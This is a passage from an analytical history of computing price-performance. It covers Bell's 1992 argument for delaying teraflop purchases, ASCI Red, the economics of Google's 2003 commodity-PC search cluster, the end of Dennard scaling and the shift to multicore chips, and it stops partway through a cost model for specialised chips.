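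McCalpin also worked out when it is better to have a slower machine of one's own than to share a faster one. His programs ran 20 times as fast on a supercomputer, the ETA-10, as on a new vector workstation from Ardent. But the workstation could run 24 hours a day, so it would finish sooner for anyone who got less than 1.2 hours a day on the shared supercomputer, as many users did. An ordinary microprocessor workstation was more than 100 times slower on his programs and would have needed over a year to run them.

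Michael Golan of Princeton raised a different objection, which favored waiting. Single processors became two to four times as fast every few years, and he thought builders of parallel machines could not keep up. His objection would have been strong if those builders had kept designing their own processors, as the ILLIAC IV team had. But a builder who buys microprocessors gets each improvement when everyone else does, and can still add more of them.

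### Prices in 1992 and the speed of real programs

Bell quantified the price gap in 1992. Two of the machines below, the CM-5 and an enlarged Paragon, were parallel computers with thousands of microprocessors. The CM-5 came from Thinking Machines, which had grown with ARPA funding, and Intel was offering the enlarged Paragon for delivery in late 1993.

| Machine | Peak FLOP/s per dollar |
|---|---|
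| Vector supercomputers | 500 to 1,000 |
| Thinking Machines CM-5 | 4,300 |
| Microprocessor workstations | 5,000 |
| Intel's enlarged Paragon | 6,000 |

On these figures, a buyer got four to twelve times as much peak speed per dollar by avoiding vector machines. The advantage was much smaller on real programs, and the first reason was limited memory bandwidth, which McCalpin had raised. To add two columns of numbers, a processor makes three memory transfers for every FLOP. One node of the CM-5 had a peak of 128 million FLOP/s, but its memory could make only 64 million transfers a second, so it could reach 21 million FLOP/s on this job, a sixth of its peak. Cray's C90 had enough memory bandwidth to reach half of its peak on the same job.

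If all vector machines did as well as the C90 on such a job, they would deliver 250 to 500 FLOP/s per dollar, compared with about 700 for the CM-5. The CM-5's advantage would then be 1.4 to 2.8 times, rather than the four to nine times it has on paper.

Messages between processors took up more time. Bell's example is a simulation in which each computer holds a cube of grid points, repeatedly averages each point with its neighbours, and exchanges the values on the cube's six faces with other computers. Suppose each computer runs at 100 million FLOP/s and takes a millionth of a second to send or receive each number. A cube with 160 points along each edge fills a 32-megabyte memory. The arithmetic and the messages each take 0.3 seconds per round, so the computer runs at half speed. With 80 points along each edge, by the same arithmetic, it would run at about a third of its speed, because a smaller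 cube has more surface relative to its volume. A bigger cube would be more efficient but would require buying more memory.

For the same reason, big parallel machines did well only on enormous problems. Intel's Delta, with a peak of 20 billion FLOP/s, reached 14 billion on matrices with about 25,000 rows and columns. Bell called the performance of machines with thousands of processing elements negligible on matrices with about 1,000 rows and columns, which were typical of supercomputer work. Someone also had to rewrite nearly every program. Bell thought an organisation that cared about cost couldn't justify this unless it gained a unique competitive advantage.

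### Bell's case for waiting

In 1992 the US government was spending heavily to reach a teraflop, a speed of a trillion FLOP/s. Buyers could already order a machine with that peak speed for about $230 million, at the CM-5's price. *1995 Observations on Supercomputing Alternatives* (Bell, 1996) gives the figure as $200 million.

Bell advised waiting until 1995, when he expected a teraflop to cost only $30 million. He assumed that better chips would quadruple performance in three years and that competition would halve the price. Together, these would improve price-performance eightfold, or double it every year. Elsewhere in the same article, though, he expected the 1995 price to be about $40 million.

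By this arithmetic, waiting is much the better choice. A laboratory that spent $200 million in 1992 would have one teraflop. If it waited until 1995, and Bell was right that a teraflop would then cost $30 million, the same money would buy 6.7 teraflops. The laboratory would have no machine for three years, but about six months after the purchase the larger machine would have done as much total work as the one bought in 1992. Or the laboratory could buy one teraflop in 1995 and keep $170 million, which is in effect what the early buyer pays for three years' use.

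Three years' use would be worth that much only to someone with programs ready to run, and Bell thought hardly anyone had them. He expected users to need a few years on smaller machines before they could find problems that justified a teraflop machine. He wanted the government to spend the money on training and software. He also saw no economy of scale in buying one giant machine centrally, since each processor cost as much in a large machine as in a small one.

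Laboratories had plenty of idle computing power. Livermore spent three times as much on workstations as on supercomputers, and the workstations were busy only 15% of the time. Bell expected workstations to give ten times the peak performance per dollar of a supercomputer by 1995. At that ratio, the idle 85% would amount to 3 × 10 × 0.85, or about 25 times the peak performance of the laboratory's central supercomputer. Because office networks were slow, only jobs that needed very little communication between machines could use this idle capacity.

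Bell thought users such as weapons designers should buy a supercomputer instead of waiting if they could justify paying for it from their own budgets. The weapons laboratories bought the first teraflop machine three years later.

### ASCI Red

After the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons, the Department of Energy set up the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) to get the computers and programs it needed to check the ageing stockpile by simulation. In September 1995 Sandia ordered the first machine, ASCI Red, from Intel for $45.6 million. It had 9,072 Pentium Pro processors, the same chips Intel sold for personal computers, and a peak of 1.8 teraflops.

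That is about $25 million per teraflop. The table compares it with the two machines on offer in 1992.

| Earlier offer | Price per peak teraflop | Fall in price | Time allowed | Doubling time of price-performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, 1992 | $200 million | 8.0 times | 3.1 years, to the order for ASCI Red | 1.0 year |
| Intel, for late 1993 | $167 million | 6.6 times | 3.5 years, to full operation in 1997 | 1.3 years |

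The second row is the fairer comparison, because it measures from delivery to delivery and both machines came from Intel with the same peak. The result depends somewhat on the price used for ASCI Red. Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE ASCI Teraflops Computer Fully Running for First Time* describes it as a $55 million computer. At that price, the two doubling times would lengthen to 1.1 and 1.4 years. Both earlier prices were also offers, which a government buyer might have bargained down.

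The gain in peak speed per dollar came about equally from faster processors and lower prices, although Bell had expected most of it to come from faster chips. Intel's 1992 offer works out at about $12,500 for each processor that did arithmetic, with a peak of 75 million FLOP/s. ASCI Red cost about $5,000 per processor, each with a peak of 200 million FLOP/s. Its processors were therefore 2.7 times as fast for 40% of the price. Bell attributed the low price to the use of PC technology. A two-processor node of ASCI Red cost $10,000, while IBM was charging almost $100,000 for each workstation in its own parallel machine.

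In December 1996, with three-quarters of its processors installed, the machine became the first computer to exceed a teraflop on Linpack, a standard test that solves a very large set of equations. TOP500, the organisation that ranks supercomputers by this test, lists that configuration at 1.07 teraflops, or 73.5% of its peak. The complete machine had a quarter more processors, and its efficiency barely fell: it reached 1.34 teraflops, or 73.1% of peak, according to TOP500's *ASCI Red* entry.

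However, Linpack suits parallel machines unusually well. In 1992 Bell estimated that large, well-written applications typically ran at a quarter to a half of a machine's Linpack speed, which for ASCI Red would be 0.3 to 0.7 teraflops. The National Research Council thought that Linpack overstated the performance of machines with mass-market processors, relative to those with custom processors, by at least a factor of two.

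Many people had expected ASCI Red to break down constantly because it was so large. Its programs often ran on all the nodes for tens or even hundreds of hours, and a hardware failure could interrupt the whole job. The designers forecast an average of 27 hours between interruptions. Even that required each processor, with its share of the other hardware, to fail only once in 28 years. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s ASCI Red, world’s first teraflop supercomputer, is decommissioned* reports that the machine averaged several hundred hours between interruptions. Stephen Wheat, one of its designers, partly credited the processor, a third-generation chip that let the team finish the design in three months. ILLIAC IV, by contrast, had failed because its builders had to debug new circuits and a new kind of computer at the same time.

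ASCI Red was the world's fastest computer on seven consecutive TOP500 lists, from June 1997 to June 2000, helped by a processor upgrade that raised its peak to 3.1 teraflops. Sandia shut it down in 2006. It was still reliable, but newer machines did far more work for the same space, power and cooling.

### How Bell's forecasts turned out

Bell was right about the main point. The price of a teraflop fell as far as he had predicted, though it took about a year longer. Thinking Machines sought protection from its creditors within a few years, so anyone who had bought a supercomputer from it in 1992 would have owned a machine whose maker had gone bankrupt. Bell was also right about the market. He had bet Danny Hillis, the founder of Thinking Machines, that in the last quarter of 1995 supercomputers working on fewer than 100 streams of data would supply more computing than those working on over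 1,000. According to *Historical Perspective and Further Reading*, a survey that year found only six computers in the world that worked on over 1,000 streams.

Gordon Bell was too optimistic about how fast computers would run real programs. In 1989 he predicted that a computer would be able to sustain a teraflop by 1995. No winner of the Gordon Bell Prize reached that speed on a real program until 1999, when a team ran a shock-wave simulation at 1.18 teraflops on a 5,832-processor IBM machine. The machine cost $110 million, more than twice as much as ASCI Red.

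Bell also wrongly expected parallel computers to develop into shared-memory machines, which are easier to program because every processor can read all the data directly. His favourite example came from Kendall Square Research, which went bankrupt as well. ASCI Red and most of its successors were collections of separate computers that passed messages to each other, and in 1996 Bell admitted that his prediction had been optimistic.

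His biggest mistake was about vector supercomputers. In 1996 he wrote that machines built from microprocessors were unlikely to take over their work, and that the transition would be costly if it happened at all. He had some good reasons. It took eight to ten of the fastest microprocessors to match the peak speed of one vector processor, and existing vector programs ran poorly on them. Japanese makers had also begun building vector processors from CMOS, the cheap and dense type of circuit used in microprocessors. He thought this was one reason the price gap between the two kinds of machine had narrowed from a factor of ten in 1992 to about three.

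The traditional American vector machine disappeared anyway. The last in Cray's line, the T90 of 1995, cost $39 million with 32 processors and reached about 60 billion FLOP/s. ASCI Red gave roughly 26 times as much peak speed per dollar. Bell later wrote that Cray Research delivered only one T90 of that size, and he dated the end of the vector era to about the time he was defending vector machines.

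Vector processors lasted longer in Japan, where NEC combined 5,120 of them in the Earth Simulator. It was the world's fastest computer from 2002 to 2004 and reached 87% of its peak speed on Linpack, against 73% for ASCI Red. But the National Research Council put its cost at $500 million, so it gave only about twice as much peak speed per dollar as ASCI Red, which Sandia had ordered seven years earlier. The Council concluded that clusters of mass-market processors were about ten times as cost-effective for programs that communicate little, and that only a small number of important applications, mostly for governments, still needed custom parts. Bell's doubt was therefore justified for some programs but not for most of the market.

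He also changed his mind about the government's role. In 1992 he wanted Washington to stop paying companies to develop supercomputers and leave progress to the market. In 2014 he called ASCI critical and successful, because it had given manufacturers a clear market and paid for the software as well as the hardware. Intel left the supercomputer business after ASCI Red, so the market alone probably would not have produced the machine.

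### Growth before and after the change

Bell's history divides supercomputing into two eras. In the first, which lasted until about 1993, one or more processors shared a single memory, and the fastest machines improved by roughly 40% a year. He also calls this a hundredfold gain per decade, but 40% a year compounds to only 29-fold. The lower figure fits his other data better, since he puts the T90 at about 64,000 times the speed of the CDC 6600, Seymour Cray's 1964 machine, a gain of 43% a year.

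Once machines built from separate computers replaced those with a single memory, the speed of the fastest machine roughly doubled every year. Bell traces two sources of this growth from the Cosmic Cube to the largest machine of 2013. The number of processors rose from 64 to over 3 million, or 43% a year, and clock speeds rose from 5 million to 5 billion ticks a second, or about 26% a year. Together, these give growth of 80% a year. For speed to double every year, each processor must also have done about 11% more arithmetic per tick each year. On this rough accounting, about half of the growth came from adding processors and a third from faster clocks.

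These rates are for the fastest computer in the world at each date, whatever it cost. ASCI Red drew 850 kilowatts, and China's Tianhe-2, the fastest machine of 2013, drew 17,800. Some of the yearly doubling therefore came from buyers paying for much larger machines, so price-performance must have improved more slowly.

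## Google's search cluster of ordinary PCs, 2003

Programs on parallel supercomputers often spent much of their time exchanging messages. Web search needs very few messages, so Google could run its search engine on ordinary PCs and a cheap network. *Web Search for a Planet* (Barroso, Dean and Hölzle, 2003) describes Google's clusters, which had more than 15,000 PCs in total.

An average Google query read hundreds of megabytes of data and took tens of billions of processor cycles. A single 2-gigahertz processor, which runs two billion cycles a second, would have needed at least ten seconds to answer it. Google also had to handle thousands of queries a second at peak times. It therefore had to split each query among many machines and run many queries at once.

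### How the cluster divided a query

Like the index of a book, a search index lists the pages that contain each word. Google's index took up many terabytes, so the engineers cut it into pieces called shards. Each shard held the complete index for a random selection of web pages.

Google sent each query to one machine per shard. Each machine found the pages in its shard that contained all the query's words and scored them for relevance. Google then merged the results into a single ranking. A second group of machines, which stored the pages themselves and divided them in a similar way, supplied the titles and extracts that the user saw.

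Each page belonged to only one shard, so a machine could decide whether a page matched without communicating with any other machine. Merging the results also took little computation, so the speedup from adding machines was nearly linear. Google could make up for slower processors by cutting the index into more, smaller shards, and it could handle more queries by adding machines with copies of each shard. It could therefore buy the processors with the best price-performance instead of the fastest ones.

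### Cost per query

Google chose its hardware by cost per query. It added a machine's capital cost, spread over the machine's life, to its running cost (hosting, administration and repairs), then divided the total by performance.

Google had its servers built to order, so Barroso and colleagues used the advertised price of a similar rack from late 2002. They compared that rack with a typical high-end server.

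| | Rack of 88 PC-class servers | One high-end server |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $278,000 | $758,000 |
| 2-gigahertz processors | 176 | 8 |
| Memory | 176 gigabytes | 64 gigabytes |
| Disk space | 7 terabytes | 8 terabytes |
| Price per processor | $1,600 | $95,000 |

The high-end server cost sixty times as much per processor as the ordinary PCs. Much of the difference went toward faster connections between its parts and greater reliability, neither of which Google's search software depended on.

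However, the two prices do not cover the same things. The $758,000, from a benchmark report by IBM (2002), is the three-year cost of a complete database system, including software, maintenance, six client machines and 406 external disk drives. The server and its memory alone had a list price of about $266,000, or $33,000 per processor. That is still about twenty times the rack's price per processor, which included disks.

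IBM ran the same benchmark, which simulates order processing, on smaller and larger machines from the same product line. The first row below comes from IBM's *TPC Benchmark C Full Disclosure Report* (2002) and the last from IBM (2003).

| Processors | Three-year cost | Transactions per minute | Cost per transaction per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $426,785 | 74,206 | $5.75 |
| 8 | $758,597 | 112,741 | $6.73 |
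| 16 | $1,674,017 | 151,744 | $11.03 |

The largest system cost 3.9 times as much as the smallest and did twice the work, which gives a scale exponent (β) of about 0.5. The exponent was about 2 in Grosch's day. Part of the difference may come from the newer software versions used in the sixteen-processor test.

A database is harder to divide than search. In *Scale-up x Scale-out*, Michael, Moreira and colleagues (2007) tested search itself on two IBM systems that each listed for about $200,000. One was a single machine with 16 processors, and the other was a chassis of 14 small servers with four processors each. They measured queries per second multiplied by gigabytes of data searched, and the chassis scored about 15,800, compared with 4,000 for the large machine.

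The large machine reached 4,000 only when the researchers ran many copies of the search program on it, each with its own 10-gigabyte piece of the data. A single copy using all sixteen processors scored about 1,100, only slightly above the 900 for one small server with four processors. Dividing the data therefore improved performance even inside one big machine. The drawback of the chassis was that someone had to manage a separate operating system on each small server.

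Google kept that cost down by making its machines nearly identical. Barroso and colleagues said that, with automated tools, maintaining 1,000 servers took little more time and money than maintaining 100.

### The monthly bill

The $278,000 rack cost $7,700 a month when spread over three years. Power and cooling added about $1,500 a month, assuming the rack used 10,000 kilowatt-hours at 15 cents each, a price that included backup power and distribution equipment. That estimate was for servers with older processors, and the $278,000 rack probably used more power. Staff and hosting cost extra, but the 2003 paper gives no figures for them.

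If a query took 20 billion cycles, the rack's 176 processors could answer about 18 queries a second, or 46 million a month if the rack was never idle. Depreciation, power and cooling would then cost roughly a fiftieth of a cent per query.

Depreciation was five times the power bill, so low-power servers were worth buying only if they cost hardly any more than ordinary ones. Halving a rack's power use would have saved $27,000 over three years, about 10% of the rack's price. Heat was still a problem, because a rack gave off about 400 watts per square foot of floor and commercial data centres could typically handle only 70 to 150. Google therefore had to leave extra space around its racks or install special cooling.

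Google expected to replace its servers after two or three years. Barroso and colleagues explained that machines older than three years were so much slower than new ones that it was hard to share the work properly between them. On depreciation and power alone, replacement seems too early. A rack that is already paid for costs $1,500 a month to run, while a new one costs $9,200 a month in depreciation and power, so the new one would have to be about six times as fast to make queries cheaper. Staff, repairs and floor space reduce the speedup needed, because an old machine takes up as much of them as a new one.

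### Reliability in software

Google left out the parts that make expensive servers reliable, such as spare power supplies and duplicate disks within a machine. Instead, its software detected failed machines and sent their queries to others with the same shard, so a failure only slightly reduced the cluster's capacity. Google already needed several copies of each shard to handle the traffic, so this protection required almost no extra hardware.

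Better hardware would not have removed the need for software that tolerates failures. In a calculation like the one for ASCI Red, *The Datacenter as a Computer* (Barroso, Hölzle and Ranganathan, 2018) shows that 10,000 servers would have about one failure a day even if each failed only once in 30 years. Two crashes a year per server is more realistic, and at that rate 5,000 servers have about one crash an hour (Barroso, *Warehouse-Scale Computing*). Once the software can cope with that, paying extra for reliable machines brings little benefit.

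The hardware cost of this approach is small. In their 2018 book, Barroso and colleagues estimate that a service with 2,000 servers needs as few as 20 spares. Most of the cost is in programming, because software that survives failures is more complicated. Search is one of the easier cases, since queries only read the index and updates are infrequent. Google could update a copy by temporarily directing queries away from it. A bank's database is harder to protect because every copy has to stay in agreement as customers make payments. Jobs that need all their machines at once, as AI training often does, are also harder to protect.

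Google also found that some hardware checks were worth paying for. Some of its early servers had memory without parity checking, a cheap way to detect that a stored bit has changed. In 2000, one of the monthly index updates failed its tests because some queries returned apparently random pages. A faulty memory chip had been corrupting the data. Programmers added checks to the index, but these could not catch every error. The next generation of servers had parity checking, and later ones used memory that also corrects most errors, once its price had fallen. Software can work around failures that the hardware detects, but without that detection every program has to check its own results.

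### When a large machine still wins

In 2003 Barroso and colleagues named three situations that justify a large machine whose processors share one memory:

- The processors do little computing for each message they exchange.
- The program's communication pattern, or the best way to divide its data, changes or is hard to predict.
- Management and software licences cost far more than the hardware.

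IBM's benchmark system illustrates the third. It needed a $16,541 database licence for each of its eight processors. Licences at that price for the 176 processors in the PC rack would have cost $2.9 million, ten times the price of the rack. Google avoided this cost by writing its own software.

The advantage of a large machine also depends on whether the whole job fits inside it. The 2018 book has a simple model of this. A task does 1 millisecond of computing and looks up shared data *a* times. Each lookup takes 0.0001 milliseconds if the data are in the same machine and 0.1 milliseconds if they are in another. With the data spread evenly over N machines, the time in milliseconds is

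1 + a × (0.0001/N + 0.1 × (1 − 1/N))

A task with 100 lookups takes 1.01 milliseconds on one machine with 128 processors and 10.7 milliseconds on 32 machines with four processors each, so the large machine is more than ten times as fast. But if the task needs 2,048 processors, even the large machines have to use the network. It then takes 10.4 milliseconds on 16 large machines and 11.0 milliseconds on 512 small ones. The large machines are only about 5% faster, and according to the book they cost 4 to 20 times as much.

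### Why very slow processors lose

Slower processors are cheaper and use less power, since halving a processor's clock speed cuts its power to roughly a quarter. But Hölzle argued in *Brawny cores still beat wimpy cores, most of the time* (2010) that replacing a few fast processors with many slower ones usually fails once each core is less than about half as fast as the better ones on the market.

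His main reason was Amdahl's law. Suppose a web service takes one second to respond, and half of that is computation it cannot split across cores. On cores a third as fast, that half takes 1.5 seconds, so the response takes two seconds even if the other half is split across enough cores to take no longer than before. Programmers then have to rework the code to get back to one second, which can cost more than the cheaper hardware saves.

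Splitting a request into more parts also makes delays more likely, because the response must wait for the slowest part. If each part has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a delay, a request with 10 parts has a 1% chance. Hölzle wrote that virtually all requests with 1,000 parts would be late, but the correct figure is about 63% if the delays are independent.

His other reasons concern waste. Every small server needs its own enclosure, cables and network port, and often its own copy of data that a larger server would store once. Small servers are also harder to use fully, because the capacity left over on each may be too small for another program. Some algorithms also do extra work when split into small pieces, because each piece runs without information about the others' results and can keep searching after they have found enough.

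Rankin (2010), in *A sea of wimpy cores*, objected that Hölzle had cited Amdahl's law but not Gustafson's, and had ignored power and cooling when he discussed infrastructure costs. The first objection is weak for a service whose users want the same answer just as quickly, but the second is stronger. Power and cooling were about a sixth of depreciation and power combined in Google's 2003 example. An estimate cited in *Wimpy Node Clusters* put energy, power distribution and cooling at about a third of a large data centre's monthly cost by around 2010, and servers at 54%.

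Slow cores do not always save power, though. Barroso and colleagues' 2018 book cites a test of servers running software that keeps frequently used data in memory. Those with fast Xeon processors did four times as much work for the same power as those with slow Atom processors.

### What large operators buy now

In 2018 Barroso and colleagues still thought that cheaper server-class machines were best for many large services. Cloud companies had another reason to avoid very small servers, because they could divide a large server among several customers but could not easily combine small ones for a customer who needed a large one.

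Processor makers have since moved towards chips with many simpler cores. Falsafi, Ferdman and Grot (2024), in *Server Architecture from Enterprise to Post-Moore*, mention an Intel line with 144 cores on a chip. They also compare one core of Ampere's Altra, a chip designed for cloud servers, with one core of a conventional Intel server chip. On web search, the Altra core did 2.65 times as much work per watt and used about a third of the power, so it must have been roughly 92% as fast, which is well within Hölzle's limit.

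Large operators have also moved away from general-purpose processors for AI. Google began using many GPUs and designed its own AI chips, called TPUs. The second generation trains a model on many boards working in lockstep, connected by the kind of fast, expensive custom network that Google's search engine didn't need.

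## The move to multicore processors after 2004

Google's search cluster ran on ordinary PC processors, which had been getting faster for two decades. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) found that single-processor performance grew by more than 50% a year from 1985 to 2004. After that it grew much more slowly, and manufacturers began putting several processors, or cores, on each chip.

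### Dennard scaling

A processor consists of transistors, tiny switches that engineers wire together into logic gates. Each time a gate changes its output, it uses a little energy to charge or discharge a wire. The power a chip draws for this is

P = C × V² × F

where V is the supply voltage and F is the clock frequency. C is the capacitance, the amount of charge the switching wires and transistors need for each volt.

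In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and its voltage by the same factor, typically 1.4 for one generation of chips. Twice as many gates then fit in the same area. Each gate's capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4, because its wires are shorter, and it can switch 1.4 times as often, so these two effects on power cancel. Switching power also depends on the square of the voltage, which halves. This offsets the doubled number of gates, so the same area of chip uses the same power as before.

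| | Voltage falls by 1.4 | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Gates per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance per gate | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Clock frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Voltage squared | ÷ 2 | no change |
| Power per unit of area | no change | × 2 |

As long as the voltage kept falling, each generation of chips had twice as many gates as the last, running 1.4 times as fast, for about the same power and price.

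The supply voltage stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor switches on at its threshold voltage, but heat gives some electrons enough energy to get through even when it is off. Leakage rises about tenfold for every 100 millivolts taken off the threshold. When thresholds were around 800 millivolts, leakage was too small to matter, but halving the threshold would multiply leakage by about 10,000. By the early 2000s leakage had become a noticeable part of a chip's power, so engineers nearly stopped lowering the threshold. They couldn't lower the supply voltage much either, because a gate slows down as the supply voltage gets closer to the threshold.

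Processors were already running hot by then. Designers had cut the work done in each clock cycle so that clock speeds could rise faster than transistors improved. They had also added complicated circuits to get more out of each cycle. If both were made with the same manufacturing technology, Intel's Pentium 4 would be about 6 times as fast as its 1989 i486 but use 23 times the power. Fans and metal heat sinks can cool a chip that uses up to about 130 watts. Shrinking a chip at that limit by one more generation without lowering its voltage would raise its power to 260 watts.

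### Intel's change of plan

In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the next version of the Pentium 4, and Jayhawk, a server chip with the same design (Burt 2004, *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon*). R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* reported that Intel brought its dual-core chips forward by 12 to 18 months, and attributed the decision to trouble making high-frequency chips and to their power consumption. Intel admitted that it had hit a "thermal wall". "Classical scaling is dead," IBM's Bernard Meyerson said in the New York Times' *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004).

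Intel's first dual-core PC chips went on sale in 2005. One of them, the Pentium D 820, had two cores running at 2.8 gigahertz. doc.surf's *Tejas and Jayhawk* lists its power rating as 95 watts, compared with 84 watts for a single-core Pentium 4 at the same clock speed. PC makers use these ratings to decide how much cooling to provide, so the ratings are only a rough guide to the power each chip used.

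*Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2019) used standard test programs to track how fast Intel's desktop processors ran a single task. Integer programs work with whole numbers and include code processing and video compression. Floating-point programs do the arithmetic that FLOP/s measures. The last column follows from the integer growth rates.

| Period | Integer growth per year | Floating-point growth per year | Time for integer speed to double |
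|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 58% | 64% | 1.5 years |
| 2000–2004 | about 33% | about 33% | 2.4 years |
| 2005–2016 | 17% | 25% | 4.4 years |

By these figures, the slowdown began around 2000, several years before Intel changed its plans. The National Research Council also published a more pessimistic estimate, that performance had grown 100-fold per decade before 2004 and would only double per decade afterwards. But that estimate used clock speed to measure performance, and later processors did more work per clock cycle. At 17% growth a year, performance increases nearly fivefold in ten years.

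Waiting for a faster processor had therefore become a much worse option. In the late 1990s a buyer could expect a processor twice as fast after waiting a year and a half, but after 2005 the same gain took more than four years. Buyers also kept their machines longer. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that people were replacing PCs every five or six years instead of every four.

### Two slower cores for the power of one

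The formula for power explains why two cores can be better than one. Suppose a designer cuts a core's clock to 80% of its former speed. The gates then have more time to switch, so the voltage can fall too. If it also falls to 80%, the core uses 0.8² × 0.8 = 0.51 times as much power as before. Two such cores use about the same power as the original and can do up to 1.6 times as much work.

Replacing one fast core with two slower ones could still improve efficiency after Dennard scaling ended. Designers could no longer lower the voltage and raise the speed at the same time, but they could still lower the voltage by giving up some speed. Without the lower voltage, two cores running at 80% speed would do 1.6 times the work of one full-speed core for 1.6 times the power, so efficiency would not improve.

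The figure of 1.6 also holds only if both cores are always busy. A program that uses only one core runs 20% slower than it did on the old chip. Under Amdahl's law, a program with parallel fraction f runs at 0.8/(1 − f/2) times its old speed. It matches its old speed at f = 0.4, and with f = 0.9 it runs 1.45 times as fast.

### A few large cores or many small ones

Designers also had to decide how big each core should be. Under Pollack's rule, a core's performance grows roughly as the square root of its transistor count, so doubling the transistors makes it only about 41% faster, though engineers at Intel put the gain at about 50%. Using the same transistors for a second core can double the chip's performance, but only on work that can be split between the two cores.

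Hill and Marty combined Pollack's rule with Amdahl's law. Suppose a chip has room for n of the smallest useful cores, and the designer merges them into larger cores that each take up the space of r small ones. There are then n/r cores, each √r times as fast as a small core. One of them does the serial work and all of them share the rest, so the speedup over a single small core is

S = 1 / ((1 − f)/√r + f × r/(n × √r))

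If a chip with room for 64 small cores has eight cores of size 8 instead, each core is 2.83 times as fast as a small one. For a program with f = 0.9, the serial part takes 0.1/2.83 = 0.035 of the original time and the parallel part takes 0.9/(8 × 2.83) = 0.040. The total is 0.075, for a speedup of 13.3.

| Design | Speedup, f = 0.9 | Speedup, f = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 core of size 64 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
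| 8 cores of size 8 | 13.3 | 21.1 |
| 16 cores of size 4 | 12.8 | 27.8 |
| 64 cores of size 1 | 8.8 | 39.3 |

The speedup is highest when the serial and parallel parts take equal time, which happens with f/(1 − f) cores. For f = 0.9 that is nine cores, however many transistors the chip has. Once a chip has room for nine cores, any additional transistors should go into making the cores bigger, and by Pollack's rule each doubling of the transistors then makes the program only 41% faster. For f = 0.99 the best number of cores is 99, so a chip with room for 64 small cores should have all 64.

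Mixing core sizes can increase the speedup further, because a large core can handle the serial work while small ones do the rest. For a chip with room for 256 small cores and a program with f = 0.99, Hill and Marty calculated a best speedup of 80 with identical cores and 166 with one large core and many small ones. Manufacturers built mixed chips, including one from AMD with four ordinary cores and 512 simple graphics cores.

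Sun and Chen (2010) were more optimistic about chips with many cores. They distinguished problems of fixed size, which Hill and Marty had assumed, from problems that grow with the computer, as Gustafson's did.

The formula also leaves out power. In 2017, Hill and Marty wrote that they had underestimated the effects of the end of Dennard scaling. If voltage and clock speed stay the same, a new generation with twice as many transistors uses about 1.4 times as much power. A chip that must stay within its old power limit can run only about 70% of its transistors at full speed after one generation, and only half after two. Engineers call the part that has to stay off "dark silicon". Flamm cites a projection that it could reach 50% of a chip by 2018, and notes that PCs were already slowing down or idling some of their cores when programs tried to use all of them at full speed.

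This is one reason core counts grew slowly, especially in laptops. Apple's MacBook Pro had two cores in 2006 and four in 2017. Server chips went from two cores to 28 in about a decade, but even that was slower than the growth in transistor counts.

### Why many programs gained little

Most programmers had written their software for one processor, because their customers could get more speed by buying a new computer. When new computers came with more cores instead of faster ones, a program written as a single sequence of steps could use only one core.

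Two or four cores were still useful for running several programs at once. Servers gained more because they handle many separate requests, which can run on different cores. The National Research Council found that experts in graphics, information retrieval and databases had also made good use of parallel hardware, but it considered them exceptions. In other fields, programmers had to find work that could be divided, then keep the cores from waiting for each other or competing for the same fast memory. Compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions for the processor, generally could not do this for them.

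Before the slowdown, rewriting a program to use several processors was often not worth the effort. A programmer in 1996 might spend eighteen months making a program run twice as fast on two processors. By then, a customer could buy a single processor that was about twice as fast and sped up every other program too.

The industry adopted multicore processors only once single processors had stalled. Transistors had been getting cheaper for decades, which made extra cores affordable but does not explain the timing. Some researchers had argued since the mid-1990s that several cores would make better use of the transistors. The National Research Council says these proposals got little attention because single processors were still improving by more than 50% a year and power was not yet a limit. Parallel programming was about as hard in 2005 as in 2000, but by 2005 there was no better way to use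 the extra transistors.

### What a transistor costs

The cost of a transistor is the cost of processing a square millimetre of silicon multiplied by the area the transistor takes up. Intel published a chart of both figures in 2015, scaled so that the 2002 values equal 1, and Flamm read the figures from that chart.

| Year | Cost per mm² | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
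| 2002 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2008 | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 2012 | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 2014 | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Intel's cost per transistor fell by about 17% a year, even though processing the silicon became two and a half times as expensive. Flamm is a little suspicious of these figures. The reported area per transistor shrank by exactly the same percentage in each of five generations, which suggests that Intel drew a trend line instead of averaging its actual products.

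From about 2012, however, many companies that pay others to make their chips complained that the newest generation had raised their cost per transistor, and an executive at Samsung, which makes chips for other companies, said the same of its own next generation. Nvidia and AMD kept using 2011 technology for their graphics processors until 2016. Part of the disagreement is about which costs to count, because Intel's figures probably leave out research and design. Flamm cites an estimate that designing an advanced chip cost less than $30 million in 2004 and $270 million in 2014. A company that sells fewer chips has to recover more of that cost from each one.

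Memory prices stopped falling at about the same time. In Flamm's data, the export price of Korean DRAM fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose by about 2% a year until 2016. DRAM stores each bit with one transistor and one capacitor, so the 2026 shortage made memory transistors far more expensive to buy. That higher price is weak evidence of what they cost to make.

Price-performance can still improve quickly when designers find better uses for each transistor. Epoch AI estimates that it has improved by 49% a year for AI chips since 2023. That is close to the growth rate of ordinary processors before 2004, but it applies only to chips built for a narrow range of work.

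### When a specialised chip repays its cost

A specialised chip can do fewer things than an ordinary processor but does them faster and with less power. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth (2018) modelled when such a chip is worth its higher price. In their model, a buyer can get one specialised chip or spend the same money on a series of ordinary processors, replacing each with a faster one after four years.

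They assume that an ordinary processor costs $100, half for manufacturing and half for its share of the design and other fixed costs. A specialised chip also costs $50 to manufacture, but its fixed costs are $30 million, shared among the N chips made. The price of one specialised chip therefore pays for ordinary processors for

T = 4 × (50 + 30,000,000/N) / 100 years

If ordinary processors improve at a rate λ per year, their average speed over those years, relative to the first one, is

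((1 + λ)^T − 1) / (T × ln(1 + λ))

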